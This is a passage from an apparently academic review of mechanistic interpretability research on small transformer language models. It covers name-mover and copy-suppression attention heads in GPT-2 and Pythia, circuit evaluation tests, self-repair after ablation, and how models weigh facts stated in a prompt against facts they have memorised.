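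In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. L9H9 copied the correct name in both groups but used different cues to find it. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the S-inhibition head L8H6 wrote the same feature at the final token. L9H9 attended to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions matched. When the correct name came first, this feature did not help, and L9H9 used more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

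The descriptions are less certain than the grouping. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fit the relevant texts reliably better than random ones, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Still, the "Kelly" example suggests that the vector at the correct name contains more information about the task than Wang and colleagues expected. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead of order.

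### Tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, while leaving the MLPs active. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ a set of heads in the circuit and $v$ a single head. The circuit had to meet three criteria:

| Criterion | Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ | small |
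| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ | small for every $K$ |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ | large for some $K$, for every $v$ |

On the faithfulness test, the circuit's 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. This is a weak test, however, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, had a gap of only 0.1.

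Completeness is a stricter test than faithfulness. Suppose a model solves a task with two identical circuits in parallel, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit is faithful because it can do the task alone. But it is incomplete, because removing its heads leaves the model working and the researcher's account empty. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the 26-head circuit showed only small mismatches with the model, while the 13-head circuit failed. They then searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time and found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the 26-head circuit failed as well. These sets were hard to interpret; one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

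In the minimality test, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under some condition. The test counts changes in either direction, so L9H6 passed even though the circuit did slightly better without it. With the other two name movers already gone, removing L9H6 raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The role of the MLPs remains largely unexplained. Removing any one MLP after the first layer had little effect, but removing all of those MLPs lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

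If the circuit finds the right name by avoiding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the milk away, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text itself wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

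### Mistakes that the circuit leaves out

GPT-2 small almost always gets the task right, so a circuit that always chose the correct name would match the model on more than 99% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the circuit separately on the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 test prompts. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

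The figures depend on the type of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing heads' outputs with those from a single other prompt instead of an average, agreement rose to 40.6% on errors but fell to 91.2% on correct answers. Their measure of faithfulness fell from 0.956 to 0.644 for the same circuit.

They then searched for missing components and added 63 combinations of head and position. On a new test set with 225 errors, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reached 41.3% agreement on errors at best, and adding a constant push toward the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the improvement doesn't come only from making the circuit wrong more often.

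The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original did not. In 120 of these cases, Zhang and colleagues made the original circuit choose the wrong name by giving its name movers and related heads the altered S-inhibition signal. Most of these errors therefore come from the signal that steers the name movers, which copy whichever name it points them to.

One cause of the errors is the object being given. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for example, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from "bone" with information from "snack". Such substitutions restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases, but 68 of these corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition outputs fixed. In these cases, the object affects the choice of recipient, partly through the inhibition signal, even though it should be irrelevant.

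A smaller group of errors involves the correct name's vector. Changing only the keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. This fits the "Kelly" result and suggests that the query, which Wang and colleagues focused on, accounts for most but not all of what steers the heads' attention.

### The same heads copy colors

Name movers would explain little about language models in general if they worked only in sentences about giving things to people. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and then compared it with the circuit for a task about colored objects. In that task, the prompt gives one solved example, lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's color. As in the name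 task, the model has to choose one of several words and copy it.

The circuits for the name task and the color task shared 25 of 32 heads (78%) when Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Several heads that copied names also copied colors. Duplicate-token and induction heads again detected a repeated word, this time "pencil". But in the color task, the repetition marks the object whose color the model should copy, while in the name task it marks the name the model should not copy.

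A different set of heads carries this information to the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherers because they attend from the final token to the object in the question. Blocking their attention to the question's words reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to random guessing among three colors. Blocking three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Even without any intervention, then, GPT-2 medium got only about half the questions right. It always chose one of the three listed colors, so the movers were copying the right kind of word but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads from the name task were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors:

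| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so these gains don't show that the model could do this by itself. The negative mover's result is also unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the score of any word it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because they work mostly by influencing other heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues hadn't changed the mover heads themselves, so the link between inhibition and copying seems to hold for colors as well as names.

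Not every task uses these heads. A task about completing a range of years relied mainly on MLPs, and only 3 of its 18 components also belonged to the name circuit. The exact overlap between the name and color tasks also shrinks with model size. Among the ten most important heads for each task, GPT-2 large had five in common and GPT-2 XL had none. Four of the ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers in the color task, but they weren't among its most important heads. Larger models may therefore use the same kind of head in both tasks even when the most important heads differ.

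### Other relations in the same weights

Path patching finds only the heads that matter for the prompts under study. MAPS, which infers a head's functions from its weights, can find heads that would copy names in other circumstances. Elhelo and Geva counted a name as copied only if it was the top entry in its own row of the head's table. All three name movers in GPT-2 small passed this stricter test, as did 21 other heads. Wang and colleagues had identified only six of those 21 as backups.

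Some of the other heads may copy names only in certain contexts. L8H11 has a name-copying score of 0.88, based on its weights. On prompts like "This is a document about John", its output ranked the name first only 23% of the time. When the prompt contained examples of names repeated after an arrow, the figure rose to 92%. The OV matrix is the same in both cases, but the head's attention to the name can change with the context. MAPS doesn't examine the QK circuit, so it can show what a head is able to write but can't predict when the head will write it.

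Name-copying heads are also necessary in newer models, at least for simple repetition. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the 70 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy on the arrow prompts from 100% to 13%, while removing random heads had no effect.

Elhelo and Geva also found that each of the three name movers in GPT-2 small implements many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues identified also link countries to their capitals, countries to their languages, or years to the following year. The threshold for these relations is lenient, because the right word only has to rank in the top ten for 15% of the pairs, so a head can meet it and still miss most capitals.

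### Copying and extracting in the same head

A name mover writes the word it attends to, and an attribute-extracting head writes a different one. In terms of the OV circuit, with $x$ for the vector a head reads and $u$ for an unembedding vector, the difference is which product is large:

$$\text{copying: } (x_{\text{Mary}}\,W_{OV})\cdot u_{\text{Mary}} \qquad\qquad \text{extracting: } (x_{\text{France}}\,W_{OV})\cdot u_{\text{Paris}}$$

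Both can be large for the same matrix, because the vectors for names and countries point in different directions. The head can therefore write "Mary" when it attends to "Mary" and "Paris" when it attends to "France", without switching modes. Its internal dimension, 64 in GPT-2 medium, limits what it can do, because all of its functions have to share it.

Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium on prompts such as "The capital of France is", using 47 countries. Seven heads attended to the country and promoted its capital, and four of them were also mover heads for names and colors. The rest of the circuit differed more from the circuits for names and colors. Much of the preparation of the country's vector happened in early MLPs, and only 4 of the 16 components appeared in all three circuits.

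This is good evidence that the same heads take part in copying and recall, but weaker evidence that they perform both themselves, because path patching lets later MLPs respond to the changed head. If a head only copied "France" to the final token and an MLP then turned it into "Paris", the head would still appear to promote the capital. In GPT-2 small, L10H0, one of the three name movers, also promoted the country's own name in Lv and colleagues' experiments on capitals, so it may only copy in both tasks.

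The weights give more direct evidence, because MAPS found a country-to-capital mapping in every head that Merullo and colleagues had identified in the capitals circuit. But MAPS applies the first MLP before the head's matrix, so the mapping could come from that MLP. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, the first MLP had a particularly large effect on what the heads read from the country, so the heads may only copy a capital that the MLP has already added.

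L9H8 in GPT-2 small, which isn't one of the name movers, is the clearest case of one head both extracting facts and moving them to the final token. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, it wrote some capital cities even from the raw word vector, before any MLP could have added them.

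## Copy-suppression heads and the effects of removing a head

The name movers in GPT-2 small raise the score of "Mary", but two other upper heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower it. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers because they attend to the correct name, as name movers do, but their OV circuits lower the score of the name they read. When the researchers flipped the sign of each head's OV matrix and repeated the copying test, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

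McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained L10H7 more fully by studying it beyond this one task, on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text. They concluded that the head's main role is to make the model less likely to predict words it is about to repeat from the prompt. Such repeats are often mistakes, but in the sentence about Mary and John, repeating a name is correct, so the same behavior makes the correct answer less likely.

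### How a head suppresses a copy

After "All's fair in love and", the right continuation is "war". McDougall and colleagues use this phrase to describe copy suppression in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love" at the final token, because "love" has already occurred in the prompt.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
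3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love".

The head can make "war" more likely without using any information about that word. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 50%, "war" 30% and all other words 20%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability of "love" falls to about 27% and the probability of "war" rises to about 44%, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The name task follows the same steps. Name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", and L10H7 attends to "Mary" because of that prediction and lowers its score. The reduction is too small to change which name the model ranks first.

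To see whether this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of OpenWebText predictions on which L10H7 had the largest effect. These predictions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the same context word was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7 acted, among the two words L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten words L10H7 lowered most. In one example, a text reports that millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe", and L10H7 lowers that prediction in favor of "passwords".

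### Evidence in the weights

The steps involving attention and suppression make predictions about the head's QK and OV circuits. Let $u_s$ be the unembedding vector of word $s$, and $e'_s$ the output of the first MLP when it reads only that word. If L10H7 is a copy-suppression head, then for most words $s$

$$\left(e'_s W_{OV}\right)\cdot u_t \ \text{ is very negative at } t=s \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_s W_{QK}\, {e'_t}^{\top} \ \text{ is largest at } t=s$$

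The left side concerns what the head writes when it attends to $s$. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 words, the attended word is among the ten that the head lowers most. The exceptions are largely function words such as "of", "the" and "their". On real text, when L10H7 gave a word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten most lowered in 78.2% of cases.

The right side concerns where the head attends. The query is a word's unembedding vector, which stands for a residual stream that predicts only that word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same word. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely matches identical words might also pass this test. To check, McDougall and colleagues used the word's first-MLP output for the query as well as the key, and the match was much weaker. L10H7 therefore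 responds to a word the model predicts, unlike a duplicate-token head, which responds to the word at the current position.

Suppression also extends to related words. In 42% of the cases in real text, the attended word was among the ten most lowered, but another word was lowered even more. This was usually a variant of the attended word, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

The head's real inputs contain more than these idealized vectors. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of each key that matched $e'$, attention to the most important words typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Restricting the query to the predicted word's unembedding direction also reduced attention in many cases. Something else in the residual stream helps trigger the head, but the researchers don't know what it represents.

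### How much of the head's effect this explains

Passing these tests doesn't rule out that L10H7 also does other things. McDougall and colleagues therefore designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It restricts the head in two ways:

- **Output.** For each word the head reads, they keep only the part of its output that lowers that same word's score.
- **Attention.** They keep the output from the 5% of context words that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replace the output from all other words with its average.

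For "All's fair in love and", this leaves only the part of the head's output that comes from "love" and lowers "love".

They then compared the model's normal output probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{keep only suppression}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{remove head}}}$$

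$D$ is zero if the ablation changes nothing, and the bars denote averages over OpenWebText. "Remove head" means mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its benefit to the model. The result was 76.9%, meaning that reducing the head to copy suppression changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head did. This figure is not the share of prompts on which L10H7 suppresses copies.

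The output restriction alone preserved 81.1% of the effect, and the attention restriction alone preserved 95.2%. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the combined version preserved 88.1%.

Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's average reduction in the model's loss. But L10H7 increases the loss almost as often as it reduces it, so these changes partly cancel in the average. The share fell to 45% when McDougall and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. The same ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 had the highest score. Some of the 76.9% may therefore reflect how lenient the test is.

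A stricter version calculated the head's attention using only the unembedding directions of words in the context. It preserved 25% of the effect, which rose to 61% when the researchers included related word forms and fitted a scale and offset for each word. There is therefore strong evidence for what L10H7 writes, but a less complete explanation of what makes it attend.

### Why a model might learn to suppress copies

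McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons, all of which they call speculative.

Copy suppression could prevent overconfidence. Raising a word's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the word is right, but raises it by 0.69 if the word is wrong and the probability of the actual next word falls from 2% to 1%. This explanation fits the finding that L10H7 spreads probability over more words and reduces a measure of overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. But any head that lowers leading predictions would tend to have these effects, so they could be a by-product.

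The heads could also correct naive copying. A topic word such as "Adobe" is more likely to occur again once it has appeared, so early heads may learn to raise its probability everywhere, even where it makes no sense. A later head could then remove some of the excess. The "love" example fits this idea, as does the finding that L10H7 often doesn't suppress function words, since seeing "of" once barely changes how likely it is to occur again. However, McDougall and colleagues point out that the function-word result fits all three explanations.

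The last explanation is that suppression counteracts a side effect of sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding. In models that do this, the vector at "love" starts out similar to the vector that predicts "love", which pushes the model to predict "love" again as the next word. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and a set of similar models trained at Stanford, all of which share the matrix. But the Pythia models, which don't share it, also have copy-suppression heads, so sharing can't be the only reason.

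A much smaller model complicates the overconfidence explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in each list were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other learned to lower the numbers it attended to. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but made the model slightly less confident and slightly raised its loss, so this suppressor normally increases confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression calibrates copying, reducing confidence in a model that is often wrong and raising it in one that is usually right. The comparison with GPT-2 is limited because the two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressor can't respond to what the copying head has predicted. Responding to earlier predictions is an essential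 part of L10H7's mechanism.

### Suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly lowered the correct name's score in the name task. They also found weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia. They haven't worked out the mechanism in either model as they did for L10H7.

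They also looked at repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model should continue. Some heads lower the score of the correct next token, the opposite of what induction heads do. Across several models, heads that did this strongly also tended to lower the score of the correct name in the name task. L10H7 ranked highest in GPT-2 small on both measures. The random sequences contain no sentences about people giving each other things, so a general tendency to suppress copies explains these heads better than a specific role in the name task.

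Copy suppression can also favor the right answer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the name task in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that copy-suppression heads help by lowering the wrong name's score. They explain that earlier components raise the scores of both names before these heads act, and that the heads then lower the score of the name that occurs more often. Whether a suppressor helps or hurts in a task therefore depends on what the earlier layers predict.

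### Copying appears before suppression in training

If suppression corrects naive copying, it should appear during training at the same time as copying or later. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and that copy-suppression heads emerged over roughly the same period, though at varying speeds. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined this period more closely in three Pythia models.

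The models temporarily got worse at the name task during training. Early on, a model gave "Mary" and "John" about the same probability. It then gave "John", the repeated name, a higher probability, and later switched to "Mary". At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model scored "Mary" higher on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout. Both names had low probabilities at that stage, averaging 2.4% for "John" and 1.2% for "Mary".

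Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name is repeated, the preference for "John" weakened. They then replaced only the values the heads read at the first "John" with those from a different name. The heads now raised the preference for the substituted name, which confirms that they copy whatever name they read.

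To find the suppressor, they replaced each head's output in the finished model with its average and chose the head whose replacement did the most damage. They then examined the same head at earlier points in training. In the table, a negative logit difference means the model gives the higher logit to the repeated name.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
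| Logit difference at that step | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Change when the copying heads' outputs are replaced | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Suppressor chosen in the finished model | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Its attention to the second "John" at the lowest point | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Its attention there in the finished model | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Logit difference at the lowest point with the suppressor's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
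| Logit difference in the finished model | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |

When the models were most wrong, copying was already harmful and the later suppressor was almost inactive. In the smallest model, the suppressor's attention to the second "John" did not reach 0.85 until 1,000 steps later, as accuracy recovered. Giving the early model only the suppressor's final weights reversed its preference. This closed 35 to 68% of the gap to the finished model, so other changes during training also matter. In the finished models, replacing the suppressor lowered the logit difference by 1.6 to 2.7, but the models still preferred the correct name on 78 to 99% of prompts.

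The Pythia suppressors attend to the second "John" and lower the wrong answer, while L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers the right one. In GPT-2 small, the heads that attend to the second "John" are the S-inhibition heads, which work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, whereas the Pythia suppressors also lower the name's score directly. Under Tigges and colleagues' explanation, the Pythia suppressors would be ordinary copy-suppression heads that respond to a different prediction. But their attention and output alone don't establish this, since a head could attend to "John" because the name is repeated rather than because the model predicts it.

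Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that helps the correct name most, so they couldn't have chosen one like L10H7, whose removal improves performance on this task. Their results therefore show when suppression of the repeated name develops, but heads like L10H7 may develop at a different time.

Copying still develops before suppression, as the naive-copying explanation predicts. Dahiya and Blondin caution that they can't say why. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the training data may happen to teach copying sooner. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, the head that later became the suppressor again had almost no effect early in training, while information about the repeated name already hurt performance. The researchers didn't identify individual copying heads in those models.

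### What happens when the name movers are removed

Copy suppression also helps explain why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers in the original study of the name task. Later components made up for most of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

Part of the explanation is that the model predicts "Mary" less strongly without the name movers, so the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to "Mary" less and stop lowering its score. McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads' preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" almost disappeared, falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

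To measure how much this contributes, they recorded each later component's direct effect on the logit difference before the name movers were ablated ($x_c$) and afterward ($y_c$). The component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together account for 39%. This is a share of the compensation, and only for this task.

Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which copy "Mary" more strongly once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues selected eight. In the intact model, four of them already behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two tend to copy "John". Negative and backup heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

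| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to "Mary" more and lower its score | attend to it less and lower it less |
| Backup heads | attend to "Mary" less | attend to it more and raise its score |

It is less clear what activates the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues edited the backup heads' input to remove the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", most of the backup heads hardly reacted. These heads must respond to some other information in that output.

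*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives evidence that the name "backup" is somewhat misleading. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. They also start copying in the name task if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act first and cancel it. If so, the backup heads are name movers in later layers, not a mechanism specifically for compensating for removed heads.

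The negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 acts before L11H10, so removing L10H7 leaves more of the copied word for L11H10 to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this interaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

### Self-repair in factual recall and ordinary text

Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that can work without them. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found strong self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout.

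They tested 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each one, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the final token with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. They found two kinds of compensation. First, in their examples, removing one attention layer made a specific later attention layer contribute more to the answer, while most others hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off. Second, several late MLPs that normally lower the model's leading prediction lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was removed. This resembles copy suppression, but MLPs do the suppressing and the suppressed word need not be in the prompt.

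In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Later attention layers did more of the compensating when the removed layer was early, but by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs did almost all of it. Because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, their results don't identify the individual heads involved.

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right word's logit and the change in the removed head's own direct effect:

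$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from word to word. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcompensated, so that the right word's logit went up. The amount restored in a single prediction can therefore be far from an average such as 70%.

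Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head that supports the leading prediction often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component changes its output, the effect on a word's logit is

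$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a word's logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the head had added 0.5, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call this a rough indication. The formula also implies a smaller problem for differences between two words. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3, the same rescaling adds only 0.06 to the lead.

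Individual MLP neurons also help offset the removal of a head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of an MLP's repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, which makes the effect hard to predict.

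This kind of cancellation also occurs when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. A larger output gets a stronger correction, so ablating a layer should also weaken the correction that follows. This pattern can't explain the results in the name task, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2. It is also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, below most of the heads discussed here.

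Self-repair may be a side effect of how models normally work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine the prediction in the current state by reducing its remaining error. A later head would then compensate for a removed head without any mechanism for detecting the damage. They found some heads that write less when their own output is already in the residual stream, as this idea predicts. But induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the idea probably doesn't apply to all heads.

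### How ablation can understate a head's importance

The following example uses invented numbers for the name task. Each entry is a component's direct effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Component | Intact model | Name mover removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Copy-suppression head | −1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
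| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

The name mover directly contributes 3.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.8. Someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that it supplies about a quarter of the model's preference for "Mary". Self-repair offsets the other 2.2, and the copy-suppression head accounts for 1.0 of that, or 45%.

Ablation would also give the wrong impression of the other two heads. Removing only the backup head lowers the total by 0.2, so the head looks irrelevant, but removing it when the name mover is already gone lowers the total by 1.4. Removing only the copy-suppression head raises the total by 1.2, which makes it look harmful, even though a head like L10H7 improves the model's predictions on average over ordinary text.

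Direct effects aren't automatically the right measure either. The name mover's 3.0 includes 1.0 that the suppressor cancels in the intact model, so its net contribution there is closer to 2.0. The backup head doesn't affect that figure, because it compensates only after the removal. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether to credit a component for producing the answer in the intact model or only for what the model would lose without it.

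Experimenters can reduce the problem by measuring both quantities and by holding later components fixed while they remove a head. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching for this reason. They also advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and suggest keeping the final scale at its original value. They are fairly optimistic about finding circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head tends to stand out even if ablation hides much of its effect. The risk is greater for heads near the cutoff, especially when some trigger more repair than others.

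The same uncertainty applies to attribute-extracting heads. Removing the heads that MAPS linked to products barely hurt recall in the Llama models, possibly because later components replaced what those heads normally write. Measuring the direct effects of all heads on the same prompts, before and after removal, would help test this.

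## When the prompt contradicts the recalled fact

Researchers study how copying, extraction and suppression interact by stating a falsehood in a prompt and then asking about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A copying head raises the score of "London", a head that extracts an attribute from "Poland" raises "Warsaw", and a copy-suppression head lowers "London" because the model is about to repeat it. These effects add together, as in Chughtai and colleagues' account of recall, so the model needs no separate step to choose between its memory and the prompt.

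A head can therefore favor "Warsaw" either by raising the true answer's score or by lowering the false one's. The first experiments of this kind didn't distinguish between the two.

### Shifting the answer with one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, gave the stated city in 26% of cases and the remembered one in 43%. Most of the other answers repeated the country's name.

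On 200 of these prompts, the researchers compared each head's direct effect on the scores of the two cities. They chose one "memory head", L15H7, which favored the remembered city, and one "in-context head" in layer 19, which favored the stated city. They then multiplied the chosen head's output by a constant. A negative constant reverses the head's effect.

Reversing L15H7 raised the share of answers stated in the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening L15H7 had a much smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall.

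Part of the large shift comes from a change in how the model phrases its answers. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name. Afterward, 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the city stated in the prompt. Once the model has started to repeat the false sentence, "London" is the obvious completion. Reversing L15H7 may therefore have made the model more likely to copy the whole sentence, as well as weakening "Warsaw".

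These results also don't show whether L15H7 extracts or suppresses. Yu and colleagues broke its OV matrix down into the main directions it writes in, and many corresponded to geographical words such as "Naples" and "Greece". However, this method assigns each direction an arbitrary sign, so a head that makes place names less likely could produce a similar list. Either way, the head seems to specialize in geography, which may be why the same intervention failed on the more varied facts in CounterFact, where both stated and remembered answers became less common.

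### Extracting the fact or suppressing the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, examined the scores for the true answer and the prompt's false answer separately. They used 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the true answer ("Apple" in this example) higher in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%.

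They first traced the competition through the layers of GPT-2 small. At the final token, the logit lens gave the two answers similar scores up to about the fifth layer, after which "Google" pulled ahead. To find out which components caused this, they computed for each one

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Google}) - \text{logit}(\text{Apple})$$

Attention layers contributed more to the lead than MLPs did. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 stood out for favoring the stated answer. The first three are the name movers from the sentences about Mary and John. L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the correct name's score in those sentences, strongly favored the true answer. Together these two heads accounted for about 70% of the network's total negative contribution to $\Delta$.

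A negative $\Delta$ alone doesn't show how these two heads help "Apple", but extraction and suppression predict different behavior.

| | If the head extracts the fact | If the head suppresses the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Where it attends | "iPhone" | "Google" |
| Effect on "Apple" | raises it | little or none |
| Effect on "Google" | little or none | lowers it |
| Effect if the prompt states "Apple" instead | still raises "Apple" | lowers "Apple" |

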